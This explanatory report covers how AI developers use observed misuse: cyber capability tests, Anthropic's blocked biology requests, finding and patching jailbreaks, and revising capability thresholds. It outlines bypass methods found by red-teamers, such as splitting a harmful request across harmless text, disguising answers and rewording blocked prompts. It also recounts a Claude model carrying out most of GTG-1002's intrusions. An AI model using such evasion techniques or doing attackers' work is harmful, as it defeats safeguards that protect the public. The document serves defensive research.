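In 2025, Google DeepMind built a set of tests around the falling cost of cyberattacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger of frontier AI in hacking is that it could sharply cut the cost of stages that used to be slow or require rare skills. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

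The starting point for the basket was a catalogue of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, compiled by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Many of the examples given are mundane, such as reading up on known flaws, making fraudulent emails more persuasive and finding sensitive documents in a large store of files. The catalogue covers the use of Gemini by known hacking groups from over 20 countries, so it offers little evidence about lone criminals, other companies' models or groups that Google had not identified.

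The researchers added a public list of major incidents and breach records from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. They looked for attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven patterns:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware and worms
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a service with traffic
- interception of communications between two parties
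- SQL injection, which slips commands to a website's database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks

They then searched each pattern for bottlenecks. They used Mandiant's records to see how real attacks had unfolded, and experts estimated the relative effort each stage had taken in historical cases. Finding a zero-day flaw can take an expert months, for example, so a model that shortened the search would remove much of the effort.

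The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that builds security evaluations. Pattern Labs had not published the challenges, which reduced the risk that the model had seen the answers in training. Some challenges required the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service. Others required it to avoid detection or pursue a broader goal across a simulated network. The model had 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn.

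| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman (a check that the model follows basic instructions) | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 1 |

The model did best at avoiding detection and attribution, with a success rate of 40%, followed by developing malware (30%), gathering information (11%) and exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). Many failures came from small errors in commands or from repeating a generic approach that wasn't working. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that evasion was easier because it needed fewer long sequences of exact commands. They judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that frontier AI at the time mainly added speed and scale.

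Fifty challenges divided among four skills give only weak evidence for comparing the skills. The method was also meant to score how much a model reduces the resources an attack requires, using measures such as time saved, but the researchers mainly published a count of solved challenges and a rough map of the stages where a model might reduce those resources.

The exercise was more useful for showing what other tests had left out. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing evaluations concentrated on exploiting flaws and did little to test evasion or keeping a foothold in a network. The Russian group that later automated the rebuilding of its malware was working on evasion, which is some support for testing it. GTG-1002 also exposed a weakness in DeepMind's set-up, because thirty commands can't show whether a model can run an intrusion for hours and resume it the next day, as Claude did.

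Later industry guidance, from the Frontier Model Forum in February 2026, recommended a similar bottleneck analysis and pointed developers to Mandiant's data on real intrusions. But it advised developers only to "consider" tying each threat model to particular capability tests. Its example of a suitable benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of ordinary software-repair tasks with no target to attack and no defender to evade. A developer could follow that advice without testing any of the steps in its threat model.

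### Preparing for past attacks

Tests built from past cases may prepare developers for outdated attacks, because attackers use a model for whatever it can do at the time. Many of the requests in Google's catalogue were for research help and pieces of code, so a tester who only reproduced them would have learned little about whether a model could carry out a whole intrusion. Within months of DeepMind's publication, GTG-1002 was using Claude to do most of the work in its intrusions. A catalogue also contains only the attempts that somebody noticed, so it may be most complete where detection is already good.

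The 2026 cases only partly support this. Attackers still relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, so a list of steps compiled from older attacks would have covered most of what they did. But it would have been a poor guide to how quickly they moved, how many victims one person could handle and how little supervision the model needed. The finding that techniques stayed the same may also be too reassuring, because investigators recognise familiar techniques more easily than new ones.

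Developers can combine observed cases with imagined ones. The Frontier Model Forum recommends studying past disasters such as the NotPetya attack, surveying experts, and holding workshops that trace how a new AI ability might lead to a new method of attack. It also suggests tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated incident. DeepMind looked ahead to some extent when it selected attack patterns for its basket. One reason for including a pattern was that AI might make it easier, and the researchers intended to keep updating the basket.

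Testers can start from a real operation and change one assumption at a time. With GTG-1002, they might first remove the human approvals, then suppose that the model no longer invents passwords, and then replace the data theft with the shutdown of a power grid. Each change is a separate guess that other experts can dispute, while the rest of the scenario remains something attackers have done. This method would still miss attacks unlike any on record, and developers depend on somebody thinking of those first.

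### Biology, where few cases are public

Developers have had far fewer cases to start from when building biological threat models. They rely on experts' judgments of how someone might make a weapon and which steps would be hardest, and on tests of what a model can do. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of potential biological misuse and said that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared such evidence from its own platform before.

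All five cases involved working scientists who had reached Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. None was an attack, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for work on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, and the platform's developers later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. In another, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models restricted the researcher to its weakest ones, which the company believes gave limited, mostly clerical help. The other three cases concerned poxviruses and toxins, and the classifiers let most of that work through.

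Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but the users in these cases were trained researchers whose work might lead to either a medicine or something dangerous. A classifier often cannot distinguish between the two. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities was through trusted access.

Such evidence is harder to interpret than evidence of hacking. A company can confirm that someone copied its files, but it is hard to confirm that a grant application was a step towards a weapon. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and an expert had to decide which of the others were worrying. Anthropic attributes the stronger biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to uncertainty about what its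 newer models can do, rather than to observed misuse, now that tests no longer clearly show that these models cannot help with dangerous research.

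## How jailbreaks found in use become red-team tests and safeguard patches

Anthropic's biology classifier did not block some scientists' requests, partly because they looked like ordinary research. Other users use jailbreaks to get answers that a classifier would normally block. A jailbreak is unusually useful evidence for a developer because engineers can run it again to find out which questions and models it works on, then use it to train a better classifier.

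After someone detects a jailbreak, staff judge how much harm it could do and how widely it works. Engineers then generate variants of it, retrain the classifier on them, check that harmless requests still get through, and release the new version. They later attack the classifier again, because users will have kept looking for ways around it.

### Finding jailbreaks

In ChatGPT's first year, many users published their jailbreaks. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, shared by 803 accounts. Most of these accounts shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. From September 2023, about three-quarters of the jailbreaks came from prompt-sharing websites, so a developer that watched only Reddit and Discord would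 have missed most of them.

The researchers tried the jailbreaks on six models, with questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. Five prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, so a jailbreak could be public for months and still work.

Chat logs also contain jailbreaks that nobody posted. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) started from about 16,850 harmful prompts in two public collections of chatbot conversations, written by people who had not been asked to test anything. The researchers read about 200 prompts and identified 35 tactics by hand, then had GPT-4 look for more in the rest. They grouped the resulting 105,000 or so examples into about 5,700 distinct tactics. That total depends on how similar two descriptions had to be for the researchers' software to count them as one tactic, but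 it is far more than a red team could list from memory.

A provider must find the jailbreaks in its own logs. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which includes ten months of time-stamped prompts, proposes a monitoring system that separates a suspicious prompt's wording from the request inside it, then tests whether that wording makes the model answer questions already known to be harmful. If it does, the system has found a jailbreak, even if that jailbreak is new to every classifier.

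Customers can report failures too. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a classifier that screens the traffic of other companies' AI products. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes how its staff gather new jailbreaks from customers, internal exercises, security forums and research papers. Some failures involve no disguise. A bank might notice that the classifier passes plainly worded requests for help with gambling because nobody trained it on that subject. To find such gaps earlier, Sangfor's software measures how far each conversation is from the training data, and staff review any cluster of at least 30 unusual conversations.

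*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes software that automatically searches public sources for new jailbreak datasets and papers at a set interval, such as every week or month, and uses popularity as a rough sign of a dataset's quality. The software will probably be slow to pick up a jailbreak that only a few people share.

In a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders to report faults. A bounty for jailbreaks also produces a record of failed attempts, which investigators of real crimes rarely have, so the developer can estimate how often attacks succeed, at least among participants.

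Anthropic planned to draw on most of these sources. Its non-binding plans from October 2024, recorded in its online policy history (Anthropic, 2026), were to update its classifiers regularly with data from monitoring, incident response, the bug bounty, and internal and external red teaming. Fast classifiers would screen conversations as they happened, and slower ones would examine them afterwards, with a model that needs little compute passing anything suspicious to a stronger one.

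### Judging severity and generality

Engineers can't treat every jailbreak as an emergency. A jailbreak matters more if it extracts help with a weapon than if it makes a model swear, and more if it works on hundreds of questions than on one. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which reliably get detailed answers to the great majority of harmful questions in a field.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains this priority with a simple model of a novice who needs help with a long series of steps. If a jailbreak has a 60% chance of producing a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would bring that chance close to 100%. The model exaggerates the protection if an attacker can look up the missing steps elsewhere, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally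 hard.

A jailbreak's severity also depends on the quality of the answers the model gives under it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right on a test of difficult science questions, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under another. A team that recorded only whether the model complied would give both jailbreaks the same priority.

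### Turning a few examples into a retrained classifier

A classifier trained on one jailbreak may learn to recognise little more than that prompt. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on generated variants of the jailbreak solves this problem. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each type soon after it appears, rather than rely on a single defence to withstand every attack. One defence they considered state of the art had failed publicly within hours of its release.

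Researchers used six types of jailbreak against GPT-4o and two smaller models, each protected by a classifier that checked the user's input. For each type, they gave the defence one or more successful examples and had another model write variants aimed at different harmful requests. They then tried five ways of using this material, from automatically written text filters to retraining the classifier.

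Retraining the classifier worked best. After one example of each attack type, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same type by 99.6%, and of modified versions that the defence had not seen by 93.6%. Much of this improvement came from training on generated variants of the attacks. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without variants and 1.3% of the time with 1,000 variants for each type. Generating more variants helped more than using a more capable model to write them.

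The experiment did not test the first step of the cycle, because the researchers assumed that someone could identify a successful jailbreak after the model had answered. It does show that a provider with an example may not need to wait for many more.

Sangfor has since built a similar process into its product. Staff confirm a failure and supply a description with at least 30 examples. For a new jailbreak, a model identifies the pattern the examples share and applies it to a stock of harmful and harmless requests. Each round produces about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The software then checks the labels and gives more weight to cases like those the current classifier gets wrong. It does this because a classifier tends to block consistently too much or too little when inputs are unfamiliar.

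Ming and colleagues report that the classifier adapts in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the earlier manual process. In the two months from April 2026, it handled 14 of 15 new problems without staff taking over. These figures are the company's account of its own product. A fast repair process enforces whatever its operator decides to prohibit, and the new problems here included "territorial-sovereignty misinformation".

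### How much a delay costs

A jailbreak keeps working until the patch is out. A provider can estimate the resulting exposure as:

harmful answers = attempts per day × share that succeed × (days to detect + days to patch)

Suppose users make 40 attempts a day with a new jailbreak and half of them succeed. The provider needs two days to detect the jailbreak and one more to patch it. The model gives 40 × 0.5 × 3 = 60 harmful answers in those three days.

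At 20 successes a day, each day saved on detection or patching prevents 20 of them. Sangfor's improvement affects only patching, because a repair round starts after staff have confirmed the failure. Detection may be harder to shorten. A monitoring rule that waited for 30 similar conversations, like Sangfor's rule for new kinds of harm, would take a day and a half to trigger at that rate, even if the software noticed every success. It would take a month to catch a careful user who succeeded once a day.

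Some exposure also remains after the patch. If the same users switched to modified versions of the jailbreak, and the patch cut their success by 93.6% as in the rapid-response experiment, the model would still give about 1.3 harmful answers a day, or another 60 in roughly seven weeks.

Whether 60 answers is acceptable depends on what they contain. Peng and colleagues think rapid response is suitable where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs a long series of exchanges that a patch can interrupt. Rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can directly cause serious harm. Anthropic's 2024 plans included a stopgap for jailbreaks that engineers could not patch immediately. Staff would adjust the model's prompting to reinforce its safety limits and pass difficult cases to human reviewers.

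### Checking for false refusals before release

A classifier that blocked everything would stop every jailbreak, so engineers also have to test each patch on harmless requests. Shen and colleagues found that after a November 2023 update, GPT-3.5 rejected many jailbreak prompts that had worked before, and they concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard without announcing it. But the updated model also refused to add 1 and 1 when they put that question inside those prompts. It was apparently responding to the jailbreak wording, whatever the question was.

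That mistake affects few people when the wording is rare outside jailbreaks, but more when jailbreakers borrow a style that other people use, such as role-play or mathematical notation. Developers therefore include harmless look-alikes in the training data. *WildTeaming at Scale* presents a public set of 262,000 prompts with responses, covering four kinds of prompt: direct harmful requests, similar requests inside jailbreaks, and harmless prompts that resemble each of these. In the paper's experiments, models needed all four kinds to refuse harmful requests without refusing too many harmless ones, and the training did not reduce their general ability.

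Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones matter even more when the harm is new and undisguised. Sangfor's harmless examples for gambling are all about gambling, and some discourage it. If they were about an unrelated subject such as cooking, the classifier could pass its tests by blocking every mention of cards.

The choice of test data can make a patch look better than it is. In the rapid-response study, retraining barely increased refusals of ordinary requests, but the harmless training examples came from the same collection of conversations as the test requests. The researchers acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result.

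Before a release, a developer can run a new classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, which engineers call a shadow deployment. Anthropic did this for a month from 1 December 2025 with a classifier for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of the traffic. On a service with ten million requests a day, that rate would mean 5,000 refusals a day. If users complain about too many mistaken refusals after release, the developer may narrow the classifier.

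### Anthropic's classifiers before and after retesting

Anthropic has published more figures on this kind of safeguard than most developers, and has publicly gone through the cycle at least once. Its Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Engineers can respond to a new threat model by changing the list and generating more examples. In the original design, one classifier read the user's prompt, and another read the answer as it was being written and could stop it at any point.

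To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Based on usage logs, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400). They submitted 113 reports. None showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine showed it answering more than six at that level.

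The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a commercial product. The better-known figures come from a later version that covered only chemical weapons. It added 0.38 percentage points to refusals and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. No bounty participant attacked that version. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

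The bounty also revealed problems outside the classifiers. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to contain many of the points on the marking scheme. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading had been the weakest part of their system. A developer that retrained its classifier on these reports without reading them might have left the software error and the grading unfixed.

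When Anthropic later retested the two-classifier design, red-teamers found 13 high-risk bypasses. A bypass counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Each classifier saw only half of the exchange, and the successful attacks exploited this by either scattering the harmful request through harmless material or disguising the answer.

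Anthropic's engineers responded by having one classifier read the answer together with the prompt. This cost half as much again, so they put a cheap classifier in front and sent it only the suspicious exchanges. In the final system the first check is a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues report these results:

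| System | High-risk bypasses | Red-team queries | Bypasses per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (older design) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
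| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk bypass took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

The reduction in compute is the most certain improvement. It is about 29-fold compared with the older design, while the advertised 40-fold figure is relative to the compute-intensive single classifier. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the older design, much less than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% given in the paper's introduction.

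The improvement in robustness is less certain because there were few bypasses. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four. If bypasses occur independently, there would be roughly a one-in-nine chance of finding no more than one even with no improvement. A developer that cites such figures in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) should include that uncertainty.

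Test results also depend on who does the testing. In the bounty for the third system in the table, no participant found a jailbreak that got the system to answer every question in detail. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort. A well-resourced attacker may be more like those experts than like the average bounty participant.

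Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, sets a goal of developing the company's internal red teaming until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounties combined. If staff find a jailbreak first, they can patch it before anyone uses it. The policy treats goals of this kind as public targets that the company will grade itself against, not as hard commitments. Since outside experts have already found jailbreaks that bounty participants missed, Anthropic could reach the goal and still be behind the strongest attackers. The comparison would also take a long time to settle if each team found only one or two bypasses in a thousand hours.

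Under the policy, Anthropic continues to use bug bounties and threat intelligence to check for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also promises classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, but this minimum would not by itself require the company to keep up with new attacks.

### Whether patches stop new attacks

The GPT-3.5 update gives the clearest evidence of a patch that mainly covered known attacks. Jailbreaks from the largest online groups succeeded 69% of the time against the March 2023 version and 67% against the June version, but only 10% against the November version. When Shen and colleagues asked the same questions without a jailbreak, the model answered about 41% of the time both before and after the update. Some of the questions were on subjects as mild as legal and financial advice. After the update, asking plainly worked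 about four times as often as using a typical jailbreak, which again suggests that the safeguard was reacting to the wording.

Lightly rewording the blocked prompts restored some of their earlier success. The average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best prompt's rate rose from 48% to as much as 86%. The researchers usually needed fewer than ten tries to improve on the blocked version.

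The rapid-response study was more encouraging because retraining also blocked most modifications that the defence had not seen. Text filters did well against the original type of attack but much worse against modified ones, while the retrained classifier lost less of its effectiveness. But the researchers had fixed their modifications in advance, whereas real attackers keep changing a blocked prompt until it works again. Peng and colleagues also note that someone who knew how the defence learned might design attacks around it.

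*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) cites long-running tests in which detectors became substantially worse as attacks changed. Regular retraining can counter this. The detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* was trained on human labels for the first month only, then retrained on its own labels, and it performed as well as a detector trained on correct labels throughout. Such a detector could still mislabel an attack as harmless and then train on that error, so it makes sense to combine self-training with the separate experiments that look for unseen jailbreaks.

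Each new patch might also weaken an old one. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that detects unfamiliar prompts and learns from them. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, compared with four for Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, and it retained earlier defences better. Ming and colleagues object that such a system adapts only to prompts that look unusual, so harmful requests in ordinary language may never trigger an update. Developers can check for lost defences by keeping old jailbreaks and running them against every new version.

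More training examples cannot fix every weakness. Anthropic's engineers, for example, had to change what their classifier could read. Even a classifier that reads a whole exchange may miss an attack like GTG-1002's, which the operators spread over many exchanges. Stopping that kind of misuse depends on monitoring that connects many requests.

Patches therefore seem to work well against attacks similar to a known one, if engineers train on enough variants, and less well against people who adapt. The most detailed evidence concerns CBRN weapons, where the attackers were mostly paid testers. Far more criminals have been documented in hacking, but Anthropic's announcements that it improved its cyber classifiers after the extortion and GTG-1002 cases are weaker evidence than a count of bypasses.

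### Models that developers cannot patch centrally

A provider can patch a hosted model for all customers at once by replacing the classifier on its servers, since every request passes through them. Customers cannot opt out of the new version.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them has their own copy. The developer can release a repaired model or an updated classifier, but cannot install either on other people's computers. Someone who wants harmful answers can keep the old version, run it without a classifier, and retrain it to refuse less. For those copies, the number of days to patch in the exposure formula has no upper limit.

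A copy of an open model may start with few safeguards to patch. In the 2023 tests, Dolly, an early open model licensed for commercial use, complied with 86% of the restricted questions without any jailbreak.

Companies that host open-weight models for others can still protect their own services. Sangfor's classifier is based on Qwen3, an open-weight model, and its customers receive updates because their traffic goes through the classifier. Such updates do not reach people who run a model privately. A jailbreak discovered after the weights are public can improve the tests and training for the next model, but the developer can no longer fix the current one for everyone.

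## What observed misuse can and cannot change in a capability threshold

Retraining a classifier after a jailbreak does not change the developer's capability thresholds. To connect a misuse case to a threshold, a developer has to separate three decisions that people often treat as one: where the threshold lies, whether a given model has reached it, and which safeguards that model then needs.

OpenAI adopted its current definition of Critical cyber capability in April 2025. On 1 September 2026, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met that definition. Two days later, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents these protections as a response to the finding.

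A developer can strengthen safeguards before deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, as OpenAI did when it tightened security around Astra in August. A misuse case that leaves doubt about a model's ability could justify doing the same.

### Thresholds by ability

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes thresholds by what they measure. The simplest measure is the amount of computing used to train a model, which works at best as a first filter. The others are the model's abilities, its contribution to a harmful outcome, and the level of risk.

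Most developers define capability thresholds by a model's abilities. Amazon's cyber threshold, which Jackson and colleagues quote, covers a model that would enable "a moderately skilled actor" to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate the development and use of exploits for them. Amazon gives the example of someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive hacking.

One confirmed case can show that a model has an ability its tests missed. If a moderately skilled customer did all this with Amazon's model, the model would have reached the threshold, whatever its test scores. But the case has to match the threshold's wording. Success by a state intelligence service would not be enough, because its experts might have supplied whatever the model lacked. The Chinese-speaking group with two computing undergraduates, which used Claude to look for zero-days, would be closer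 to Amazon's description, but the skill of its other members would matter too. It is unclear which cases count when a threshold doesn't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert, an omission that Jackson and colleagues criticise.

If a threshold depends only on what a model can do, further cases add little once one has established the ability. The number of cases matters more if the threshold's wording includes reliability or scale, as OpenAI's High threshold does when it refers to bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations.

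A case of misuse can also be a reason to lower the threshold. Developers choose an ability as a proxy for harm, so if attackers cause the harm with a less capable model, the developer has set the threshold too high. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe how a developer could set the threshold by deciding how much risk is acceptable, building a risk model that links abilities to harm, and finding the ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. For the last step, they suggest using data on near misses and small-scale harm, among other things.

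Suppose a developer will accept up to $1 billion a year in added harm from break-ins (all figures here are invented). It expects 100 criminals to use its model and each break-in to cost $100,000. It estimates that a model that needs regular human approval would add two break-ins per criminal per month, or $240 million a year in harm. A fully autonomous model would add 50 per criminal per month, or $6 billion a year. The developer therefore sets its threshold at full autonomy.

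It then catches a criminal who managed 30 extra break-ins a month with a model that needed approval. If all 100 criminals could do the same, the added harm would be $3.6 billion a year, and the threshold would be far too high. If the other 99 still managed only two each, the total would be about $274 million, and the threshold could stay where it was. The threshold should come down if the average exceeds about eight extra break-ins a month per criminal. More cases would help show whether this criminal was typical.

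### Thresholds by outcome and by risk

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes threat scenarios that could lead to them. A model reaches Meta's High threshold if deploying it "could substantially contribute to any threat scenario associated with a catastrophic outcome". In one scenario, AI finds and exploits flaws in popular software much more cheaply or quickly than anyone could without frontier AI. Expert teams would take a month or more on average to find these flaws.

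A misuse case can show that a model contributes to one of the listed scenarios, or reveal a scenario that nobody had thought of. Meta uses serious incidents and near misses in its threat modelling, and may add or remove outcomes. Adding a scenario leaves the definition of High unchanged but lowers the threshold in practice, because a model then has one more way to reach it. Meta includes only outcomes that nobody could currently bring about without general-purpose AI, so evidence that attackers had achieved one with ordinary tools would be a reason to remove it.

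A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe harm may be. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI equivalent might limit how much a model could add to the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of this kind, and in 2026 Jackson and colleagues still found that cyber thresholds generally lacked explicit probabilities. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which specifies severity but not likelihood.

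The number of misuse cases, corrected for cases that go undetected, changes the risk estimate that a developer compares with its risk threshold, but it does not determine the threshold itself. How much harm to accept in return for a model's benefits is a value judgement, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate authority to make it. A developer that finds more harm than it expected and then raises the threshold has become more tolerant of harm, which the observation alone cannot justify.

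Case counts can also change which safeguards are needed while the threshold stays the same. Google's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists the "historical incidence" and severity of related events among the factors for judging whether safeguards are adequate. Safeguards have to be stronger if past events suggest that misuse of a model at the threshold is likely, and can be weaker if they suggest it is unlikely. The Frontier Model Forum treats the standard for adequate safeguards as a separate threshold from the one for capabilities.

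### An intrusion with a few human decisions

Suppose a developer's threshold is the ability to carry out an entire intrusion without human intervention, and its current model has tested below that level. Investigators then find that a customer chose a target and approved ten steps while the model did everything else, much as in GTG-1002. The developer could respond in at least four ways.

The developer could leave the threshold unchanged, say that the model has not reached it, and strengthen the safeguards. This follows the threshold's wording most closely, since a person did intervene. It is also the quickest response and doesn't require the developer to rewrite its policy on the basis of one case. But if the harm is already as bad as the developer feared from full autonomy, the threshold no longer marks the point where stronger safeguards are needed, and the next model with the same ability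 might be released without them.

The developer could instead conclude that the model has reached the threshold because the approvals were a formality. It can check this in the logs. If the customer approved everything, a script that always answered yes would have produced the same attack. If the customer rejected one step in five because it would have ruined the attack, the model alone would have completed all ten steps only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), assuming that errors are independent. With one bad step in fifty, it would have succeeded about 82% of the time. Testers can then repeat the operation on a simulated network without the approvals. The customer still chose the target, so the developer also has to decide whether that choice counts as "human intervention".

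Another option is to lower the threshold to cover intrusions that need only occasional human decisions. This could make sense because the developer cares about harm, and ten quick approvals may do little to limit how many victims one person can attack. An undated critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, raises a similar concern about the word "automating" in OpenAI's High threshold, since AI might greatly increase what human attackers can do before it automates their work. One reason to keep the threshold where it is is that one unusually skilled customer may have achieved something that few others could. A lower threshold would also apply to more models, and restricting them could affect defenders who use them to test their own networks.

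The developer could also keep full autonomy as its top threshold and add a lower one for intrusions in which humans make a few of the decisions. Models that reached the lower threshold would need stronger monitoring and access checks, while the strictest measures would still apply only to autonomous models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, several frameworks already use tiers in biology to trigger action well before the risk becomes intolerable. A new tier complicates the policy, and a developer might use it to delay the measures required by the top threshold.

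The sensible first step is to repeat the operation without approvals, which may show that the model has already reached the existing threshold. If it hasn't, and the risk model indicates that other attackers could carry out the same kind of operation, adding a tier seems better than replacing the threshold because outsiders could still compare new models with the original standard.

A developer with an outcome threshold like Meta's might not need to change it, because a model can contribute substantially to a scenario even when a person makes some of the decisions. The disagreement would be about what counts as a "substantial" contribution and whether the harm was large enough to be catastrophic.

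### Whether thresholds should move

A company has the strongest commercial reason to move a threshold when a valuable model is about to cross it. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and argue that setting limits in advance makes this harder. If a company can reconsider its thresholds after any new case of misuse, setting them in advance gives much less protection.

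Outsiders may be unable to tell why a threshold changed. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework proposed that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed this measure, and Jackson and colleagues report that the reason is unknown. It may have been a good one, for instance that time saved turned out to be a poor guide to harm, but critics cannot check.

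One argument against fixed thresholds is that they preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote them, who usually had few real cases to learn from. If attackers do serious damage with models that only assist them, a threshold set at full automation will trigger safeguards too late. Early thresholds can also be too strict. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have tended to focus on whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, without considering how likely that harm is.

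A threshold can still shift when its wording stays fixed if the developer compares each new model with the latest public tools. Ten successive models that each add 5% to the risk would raise it by 63%, even if no single increase counted as significant. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Comparing every model with the tools available in one fixed year avoids the problem, but it may hold a careful developer to a standard that its competitors ignore.

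A threshold can also shift when a company paraphrases it. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires a model to work "without human intervention", but OpenAI described Astra as able to work "without a person guiding each step". The model in the example above would fit the second phrase but might not fit the first. OpenAI may have meant only to explain the definition in plain language. But a company that judged its models by the looser phrase would lower its threshold without editing its policy.

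As a partial solution, Koessler and colleagues suggest setting limits on risk and using them to help decide where the capability thresholds should lie. The developer could then keep its risk limit fixed and adjust the thresholds as evidence about attackers improves. Developers could still make judgements that suit them, but much of this would happen in the risk estimate, and Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that companies would have an incentive to make their estimates artificially low. They therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. Even so, critics can challenge an assumed number of attackers more easily than an unexplained change in a threshold's wording.

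The case for learning as one goes also depends on whether small harms come before large ones. The critique of OpenAI's framework argues that they probably will for hacking and for biological and chemical misuse, at least when a developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. The Frontier Model Forum is less optimistic and says the extreme risks that frameworks address typically lack adequate warning signs. The critique's argument is more convincing for hacking, where many thefts and extortion attempts are likely to come before a national blackout. In biology, the first successful attack could be catastrophic, so developers have more reason to set cautious thresholds before they see any misuse.

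### What a developer would have to publish

To judge whether a threshold was changed to correct it or merely for convenience, readers need the old and new wording and a statement of which decision changed. Even with both wordings, it can be hard to tell whether the threshold has become easier or harder to meet. An earlier Meta scenario involved breaking into a fully patched environment with state-of-the-art security. The current version requires only security practices typical of that kind of environment, but adds that the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. A model might therefore meet either version without meeting the other.

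The most useful addition would be a list of current and forthcoming models, with the developer's judgment of whether each one meets the old and new versions of the threshold. Readers could then see whether the change exempted a model that was about to be released.

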